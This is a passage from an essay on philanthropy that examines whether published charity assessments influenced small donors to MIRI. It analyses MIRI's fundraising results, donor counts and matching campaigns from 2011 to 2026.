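In July 2026 Mowshowitz planned to publish a new edition of his guide soon, but on 1 December he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had not found the time. He published a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, his own policy organisation, and a shorter account of his top picks and his view of the funding landscape. In the 2025 edition, still his latest full guide, he wrote that his confidence in a charity falls somewhat when his information is out of date. Readers should therefore probably rely a little less on that edition's entry for MIRI after a year of such rapid change.

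Mowshowitz had meanwhile become an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026 to let other funders use the S-process. Funders pay a fee of 5% of their grants, including 2% for the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. Mowshowitz expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, which would give the evaluators a total of about $400,000 if all of it followed their recommendations. He recommended the platform to his readers and disclosed that he would take part.

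Lightcone Commons invites people who are giving away at least $100,000 in a year to join as funders. They can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money. Four years earlier, Sempere had suggested that a review of AI safety charities would do the most good if large funders read it. Evaluators can now earn money by writing for those funders. Larks published his reviews for anyone to read, but a person with $500 to give cannot join Lightcone Commons as a funder to read its evaluations.

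MIRI also asked supporters for more than money. It proposed a march on Washington that would go ahead only if 100,000 people signed up, and *Open Thread 451* included a request that readers add their names. A large funder can't attend in a small donor's place, though it could replace their $100 donation. The sign-up condition, known as an assurance contract, spares people from turning up to a march that almost nobody else attends.

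The same post recommended the PauseAI movement, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, but warned that its global and American organisations had recently split. PauseAI US organises protests and letter-writing campaigns, and has had little support from large grantmakers. A donor who agrees with MIRI that a halt is needed might reasonably give to PauseAI US instead, since a few thousand dollars could make more difference to a small group. The donor would have to weigh that against the split and a much shorter record than MIRI's.

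### An index without verdicts

Another yearly publication took over part of Larks's work. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) indexed as many active lines of technical AI safety research as its compilers could find. One of them, Gavin, wrote that the review included any work he had heard of that at least one person had recently pursued. A typical entry gave the idea behind the research, some of the people involved, recent results, funding sources and published criticisms.

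Larks had used this kind of information to decide where to give. The index, by contrast, stated that directing donations was not its main aim. It suggested a few funds and a training programme to readers who wanted to give, but did not compare research groups as places to donate. It listed Yudkowsky's criteria for judging an AI project, such as whether the project can keep secrets and is committed to the common good, but left the scores blank. The stated reason was to remind readers how little people in the field often know about each other.

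The index also left out governance and advocacy. Gavin called such work good but thought it attracted attention without his help. A donor could therefore use the 2023 edition to look for alternatives to MIRI's earlier mathematics, but not to judge the campaign that was replacing it.

### Donors who want to know what they are buying

When MIRI published its 2024 update, a reader complained that it had barely any details of what the organisation had done that year, and asked why anyone should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details. Much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing projects that MIRI would announce later. The staff member thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

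The 2025 appeal had more to report, including the book and the draft treaty, but the complaint came up again. The argument on MIRI's side was that it needs the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in advance. On this view, donors who trust MIRI's judgement can fund its experiments as a whole and hope that a few succeed, while those who want to know exactly what they are paying for, as they can with mosquito nets, should give MIRI less.

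This is fair advice, and more candid than most fundraising. It also relies heavily on trust, which is hard for a stranger with a few hundred dollars to establish. As Karnofsky argued in 2012, a group with so broad a mission needs stronger evidence that its people are exceptional. Without giving up its freedom, MIRI could supply some of that evidence by listing its main projects of the past several years, what each cost, and whether it worked. Donors could then judge how well MIRI had chosen its projects before paying for new ones.

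## What the fundraising record shows about small donors

### What donors said about the assessments

In 2012 a LessWrong reader asked how many people there agreed with Karnofsky's advice about donations. The reader wanted reasons more than a head count, because the people who chose to answer might not be typical. Few of the replies in *How many people here agree with Holden* describe changing a donation because of Karnofsky's post.

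One person had last given to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended, and already planned to keep following GiveWell. Another gave everything to the Against Malaria Foundation, but was open to supporting the Singularity Institute once it published more peer-reviewed work. A third found Karnofsky's analysis largely sound but said it "didn't have much of an effect on my donation practices". This reader couldn't evaluate the Institute's research, and thought an elaborate con might look much the same from outside, but valued its efforts to publicise the danger from AI. Someone who gives for that reason can accept much of what Karnofsky wrote about Friendly AI and keep giving.

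The accounting student who objected to the lack of an outside audit also advised a friend not to give. The friend later wrote on LessWrong that others need not stop donating unless audits mattered to them, but did not say whether the advice had changed any donations.

Karnofsky's criticism also helped MIRI win at least one donor. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous supporter gave it as one of their biggest reasons for trusting MIRI. The supporter thought Karnofsky's tool AI proposal was plainly wrong, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had rejected it on similar grounds. The supporter reasoned that if someone as intelligent as Karnofsky could misunderstand the problem, few organisations could work on it properly.

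This donor knew the reasoning might sound arrogant and spent four months checking it before feeling confident enough to give. Even then, the donor waited until MIRI's 2013 summer matching challenge provided a reason to act. Yudkowsky's writing, Karnofsky's critique and the offer of matching money all contributed to the gift, and the donor would have struggled to say how much each mattered. MIRI also chose which story to publish, so it isn't evidence of how common such a reaction was.

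Later donors who wrote about their choices were often vague about what part assessments had played. The blog post *2016 Donations* (2016) reports a small gift to MIRI, made as a vote of support even though the donor was unsure that MIRI's output was useful. The post refers readers to Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for other views but does not say that either influenced the gift. It does say that another gift, to a charity promoting meat substitutes, relied partly on a recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators.

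Larks said some donors had told him that they benefited from his reviews or made particular decisions because of them, sometimes years afterwards, but generally without any figures. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, though Larks didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result. He had never been sure how many people he was helping. The reviews got many votes on the forum, but so did posts that had taken far less work. One reader offered to pay for editions covering 2022 and 2023.

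### Who leaves a record

MIRI counted 571 funders in 2016. Cotton-Barratt, Muehlhauser and a few others explained their gifts in public. People who write about their donations probably read more assessments than other donors do, so their accounts are likely to exaggerate how much assessments matter. But someone who reads a harsh review and gives to another charity instead has no particular reason to announce it, and MIRI won't know that it lost a gift.

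MIRI has published one survey that reached beyond people who volunteered their views. For *2013 in Review* (2014), it asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they found the organisation and why they gave. About 35 people answered. Twenty-one had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or an earlier blog, and four through his Harry Potter novel. Nearly all said the mission was highly important, and about half mentioned the new focus on technical research or its results.

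The published summary doesn't mention any outside assessment. But many of these donors had come through the website where Karnofsky posted his critique, so many had probably seen it. Some may have liked the research focus because it addressed one of his complaints, and asking them why they gave would not reveal that. The survey also missed everyone who gave $3,000 or less or had stopped giving.

Those smaller donors are most of MIRI's supporters. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) groups the 358 donors to its December 2017 campaign by gift size. Forty-two gave between $5,000 and $50,000, totaling $631,595, and 75 gave between $500 and $5,000, totaling $113,556. Only a handful gave more than $50,000, so about 235 people, nearly two-thirds of the donors, gave less than $500 each. Together, their gifts made up less than 5% of the $2.5 million that MIRI raised. An assessment could therefore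 have changed the minds of most of MIRI's donors without much effect on its income.

### Fourteen years of fundraisers

The table lists MIRI's main appeals from 2011 to 2025, but it isn't complete. The matching column covers special campaigns in which somebody agreed to add to other people's gifts. The average includes employers' matching donations because MIRI rarely reports them separately.

| Fundraiser | Total raised | Special matching | Donors | Average without special matching |
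|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2011 | $250,000 | $125,000 | – | – |
| Summer 2012 | $300,000 | $150,000 | – | – |
| Winter 2012–13 | $230,000 | $115,000 | – | – |
| Summer 2013 | $400,000 | $200,000 | "dozens" | – |
| Summer 2014 | $400,000 | $200,000 | 116 | $1,700 |
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | none | 263 | $2,400 |
| Winter 2015 | $351,298 | – | 175 | $2,000 |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,248 | – | 251 | $2,350 |
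| Winter 2017 | $2,504,625 | $300,000 | 358 | $6,200 |
| Winter 2018 | $951,817 | about $290,000 | 348 | $1,900 |
| Winter 2019 | $601,120 | $46,000 | 259 | $2,150 |
| Winter 2025 | $3,402,437 | $1,600,000 | about 350 | $5,150 |

Few donors gave amounts close to these averages. The 2017 average is about $6,200, but most donors gave less than $500. Vitalik Buterin's gift of $763,970 made up 30% of the total. Without the gifts above $50,000 that MIRI listed and the $300,000 match, the average falls to roughly $2,600, which is much closer to the averages for other years.

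The counts are approximate too. Later in January 2018, MIRI's blog gave the 2017 count as 341 donors, and the 2018 total appears elsewhere as $947,000. In 2019 and 2025, MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person, so the true numbers were higher.

The campaigns of summer 2015, autumn 2016 and winter 2019 drew 263, 251 and 259 donors, and each raised about $600,000. Open Philanthropy published its critical review shortly before the 2016 campaign, and Larks had stopped giving by the 2019 campaign. The similar results may suggest that small donors took no notice of either, but they don't prove it.

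But the group of about 250 donors changed each time. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), only 45% of those who gave in 2015 gave again in 2016, or about 220 out of 491. The other 350 or so donors in 2016 were new or had last given before 2015. MIRI says this retention rate is typical of American charities. With so much turnover, an assessment could have put off 50 donors and attracted 50 others without changing the total.

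The number of donors rose most sharply between the summer campaigns of 2014 and 2015, from 116 to 263. Nobody published an assessment on the scale of Karnofsky's or Open Philanthropy's in that time, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and in January 2015 leading AI researchers met safety organisations at a conference in Puerto Rico. When Soares (2015) launched that summer's appeal, he described "quite a shift" in how much attention the subject received.

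Unusual events can also inflate the count for a whole year. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) attributes most of that year's growth in new donors to SV Gives, a one-day event that brought in about $175,000. About $63,000 of this was prizes and matching money from donors who would not normally have supported MIRI. Many people who had stopped giving also made small contributions that day.

### The year after Karnofsky's advice

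Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money in May 2012, and the Institute held its usual summer appeal soon afterwards. Partway through July, *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) reported $70,000 raised towards a goal of $150,000. Donors reached the goal on 29 July, as Helm announced, and matching gifts doubled the total to $300,000. MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011) reported that donors had given $125,000 before matching in the previous summer's appeal. The first summer appeal after Karnofsky's critique therefore raised 20% more than the previous year's.

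This rules out a collapse in donations, but not much else. A matching drive more or less stops when the matching money runs out, so its total reflects the size of the target more than how much people were willing to give. In both years donors reached the target two days early. If Karnofsky had persuaded somebody to withhold $5,000, another supporter might have filled the gap before the deadline, leaving the published total unchanged. Some of the 2012 money was also for rationality training, since donors could reserve their gifts for the Center for Applied Rationality while it was still part of the Institute.

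The winter appeal met a lower target. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success* (2013) reports that donors gave $115,000, which matching again doubled. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed* (2013) reports that the summer appeal raised $400,000, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser at that time. One supporter gave exactly $555 in the last few hours because MIRI had announced that it was short by that amount.

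Over the twelve months from March 2013, MIRI took in about 75% more than in the previous twelve. This included a single $525,000 cryptocurrency gift from Jed McCaleb, then a new donor. Without McCaleb, the growth would have been less than 20%. MIRI warned that the two years were hard to compare, because some supporters used to buy tickets to the Singularity Summit instead of donating, and others had moved their support to the Center for Applied Rationality when it separated from MIRI.

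The totals don't show whether donations would have grown faster or more slowly if Karnofsky had said nothing. They might have grown more slowly, because MIRI's new focus on research was popular with donors and answered some of his criticism.

### The donors who waited in 2016

The autumn 2016 appeal is a better place to look for an effect, because several assessments appeared within a few months. Open Philanthropy published its review on 6 September, MIRI's appeal ran from 16 September to 31 October, and several people publicly recommended MIRI late in the year.

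MIRI said at the start of the appeal that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. By the end, it was about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target. MIRI's best guess in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year, though it also considered the possibility of a real decline in support. It had held only one fundraiser that year instead of the usual two.

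Donors then gave about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, and MIRI had made up the shortfall by the 22nd. MIRI thought public posts might have motivated some of these gifts, and named the same four people whose evaluations it had called endorsements. This is the most direct link MIRI has drawn between assessments and donations. But its data suggested that existing supporters had waited to give, since there was no sign of a group of new donors arriving at the last moment.

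A comparison with 2015 supports this. That year's summer appeal and the December appeal described in MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) together raised about $983,000. The autumn appeal and December gifts of 2016 raised about $1,019,000, only 4% more. The recommendations probably brought in little or no money that MIRI would not otherwise have received, unless they made up for donations that the critical review had driven away earlier in the autumn.

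The Open Philanthropy review also came with a $500,000 grant, which makes the review's effect even harder to identify. Someone who read it and gave less in October might have been put off by the criticism, or might have thought MIRI needed their money less now that it had a large funder. Another reader might have seen the grant as a sign of quality and given more.

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, offered a different explanation in *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016). He thought MIRI should have been attracting more donations, because it seemed increasingly competent and more people were willing to worry about AI, but gifts from its usual supporters had stagnated. He suggested that MIRI used to benefit from a sense that there were two tribes, one that cared about the risks and one that promoted AI. By 2016 mainstream researchers were giving talks similar to MIRI's, so supporters had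 no opposing tribe to rally against. Other safety organisations had also begun to attract large sums.

McCluskey disliked the incentive this created, because it would reward charities for being alarmist and for claiming to fight powerful enemies. This was part of the reason he made a modest donation to MIRI, his first since 2009. The theory is plausible, but the stagnation was brief. He posted the theory on 22 December, the day MIRI announced that it had met its target, and the number of funders rose by 16% in 2016 as a whole. The number grew much faster the following year, to 745, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

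### Eight explanations for 2019

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* provides the clearest evidence that an assessor's complaint mattered to small donors. MIRI raised $601,120 of the $1 million it had hoped for. It listed eight factors that might have contributed to the shortfall and said it did not know how much each one mattered.

One was the policy of keeping most research private. Several donors had told Colm Ó Riain, who ran MIRI's fundraising, that they disagreed with the policy or couldn't compare MIRI with other charities without more published work. The review added that a 2019 survey of alignment research, evidently the one by Larks, had featured these concerns prominently.

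Some of MIRI's donors shared Larks's objection to the policy, and at least a few held back money because of it. They may have got the objection from him, but anybody who read MIRI's announcement of the policy could have reached the same conclusion. The people who complained to Ó Riain may also have done so before Larks published anything that year.

MIRI's other seven explanations were these:

- Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors said they were waiting for the price of ether to recover.
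- Changes to American tax law in 2018 had led some people to alter the size or timing of their gifts.
- MIRI took part in one special matching campaign, compared with three the year before.
- MIRI had grown so much that an extra dollar might seem less useful.
- Between one and four large donors strongly affect each fundraiser, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000.
- Some supporters had given up "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and had gone to work directly on problems they cared about.
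- MIRI had usually told supporters that it was better to give now than later, so some may have made their 2019 gifts early.

Cryptocurrency explains a lot of the fall from the 2017 peak, when it made up 66% of the money raised. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) says that cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the 2018 total, or some $57,000. Low cryptocurrency prices therefore can't account for most of the further fall of about $350,000 between 2018 and 2019.

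Matching accounts for much more of the drop from 2018 to 2019. In 2018 professional poker players matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI, and Facebook matched another $40,000. With a smaller cryptocurrency campaign, the special matches came to about $290,000. In 2019 MIRI had only the Facebook match, worth $46,000. Excluding these matches, the total fell from about $660,000 to $555,000, a drop of 16% instead of 37%. Some donors had probably given in 2018 because of the matches, so even this smaller drop can't all be blamed on MIRI's secrecy.

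The cryptocurrency campaign may also have made the number of donors in 2018 unusually high. It rewarded charities for attracting many donors as well as large sums, and MIRI's supporters noticed that a very small gift could earn an exceptionally generous match. They made 64 qualifying donations, and MIRI won more than 91% of the matching money. If most of those donors would not have given otherwise, they could explain a large part of the fall from 348 donors to 259. Another part may come from MIRI counting all anonymous donors as one, since it had many more of them in 2019, possibly because of new privacy laws.

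The tax explanation is harder to test. The new rules already applied in 2018, so they don't obviously explain why 2019 was worse. But under those rules, some people save tax by giving two years' worth of donations in one year, and a donor who did this in 2018 would have given nothing in 2019. In MIRI's accounts, that donor would look the same as one who left because of the nondisclosure policy.

The policy also does not seem to have driven donors away at once. MIRI announced it in November 2018, around the start of that year's five-week fundraiser, and Larks announced in December that he could not give. The campaign still comfortably passed its main target of $500,000 and attracted nearly as many donors as the year before. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that the number of new donors fell by 27% over 2018 as a whole, but most of that year had passed before the announcement, and the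 number of returning donors grew. If secrecy drove away many small donors, they probably left later, after a year in which they had seen little new research.

### New donors and very large gifts in 2025

MIRI did not hold another fundraiser for six years, probably because it did not need one. Ó Riain announced that in 2021 a long-time supporter promised it $2.5 million a year for four years, plus about $5.6 million more in 2025. By the time MIRI appealed to the public again, it had turned from research to advocacy.

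MIRI asked for $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added its full match of $1.6 million. Of the donors' total, 155 returning donors gave 62% and 195 new donors gave 38%. That averages about $7,200 per returning donor and $3,500 per new donor, although about 50 people who gave roughly $5,000 or more must have raised both averages.

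More than half the donors were new, which suggests that MIRI's change of direction brought in many people who had never supported its mathematical research. The figure doesn't show what attracted them, and they could have read the book, heard an interview with its authors, followed Mowshowitz's guide or wanted to secure the matching funds. Six years had also passed since the last appeal, so many may have been students in 2019.

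The timing of their gifts doesn't show much about the guides' influence either. Donors gave $514,853 before Christmas Day and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December alone. The tax year and the matching offer were both about to end, and MIRI says that supporters rallied to secure the match. A guide published in November might have persuaded someone who didn't give until New Year's Eve, so a week with few donations after a guide comes out is poor evidence that it persuaded nobody.

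In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its goal. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million. Between them they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors had. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. (Moskovitz does not appear among the largest names on MIRI's April 2026 list of top contributors, so that list evidently leaves out some of its biggest gifts.)

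The anonymous gift may have funged against small donations. MIRI's first count of the December donations was just over $1.6 million, which left it about $2.8 million short of its goal after matching. The anonymous donor offered almost exactly that amount. If the donor chose it to fill the gap, an extra $1,000 from a small donor in December would have reduced the anonymous gift in January by $1,000. December donors could not have known this. The gifts that secured the match still mattered, since MIRI might otherwise have lost the matching money.

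### How to measure an assessment's effect

GiveWell (2017) counted $91.6 million in 2016 donations to its recommended charities, including only donations it was confident its recommendations had influenced. Many of the donors had cited its research when they gave. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the assessments of MIRI. Even GiveWell's count does not show how many donors would have chosen the same charities without it.

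The most convincing test would be an experiment. Before its next appeal, MIRI could write to everyone who gave the previous year and include an outside assessment in half the letters, chosen at random. Cryptocurrency prices, tax law and the news would affect both groups of donors equally, so a difference in giving would probably come from the assessment.

MIRI may have too few donors for this to work. If it wrote to 600 people, 300 in each half, and about 45% of those who got the ordinary letter gave again, luck alone could easily produce a difference of several percentage points. An assessment would have to change the rate by about eight points before anyone could be reasonably sure it had an effect. MIRI would need roughly 3,000 people, several times as many as give in a year, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point change. The amount of money given would be an even worse measure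 than the number of donors, since one gift like Buterin's could decide the result. MIRI would also have to be willing to send its supporters criticism of itself, and some of those who got the ordinary letter would probably read the assessment online anyway.

It would be easier to compare MIRI with other charities. In December 2018 Larks gave to GCRI and CHAI but not to MIRI, and all three faced the same tax law and much the same economy. If the number of small gifts fell by 20% at MIRI the following year and by 15% at GCRI, and nothing else had affected the two charities differently, his verdict could explain at most a small part of MIRI's decline. The comparison would need several years of data on each charity's small gifts, excluding grants and matching money.

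It would still not separate the effect of the review from the effect of what Larks was reviewing. MIRI's secrecy might have driven donors away even if he had never written about it. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask donors, both those who stopped giving and those who continued, what they had read, when they decided and where any redirected money went.
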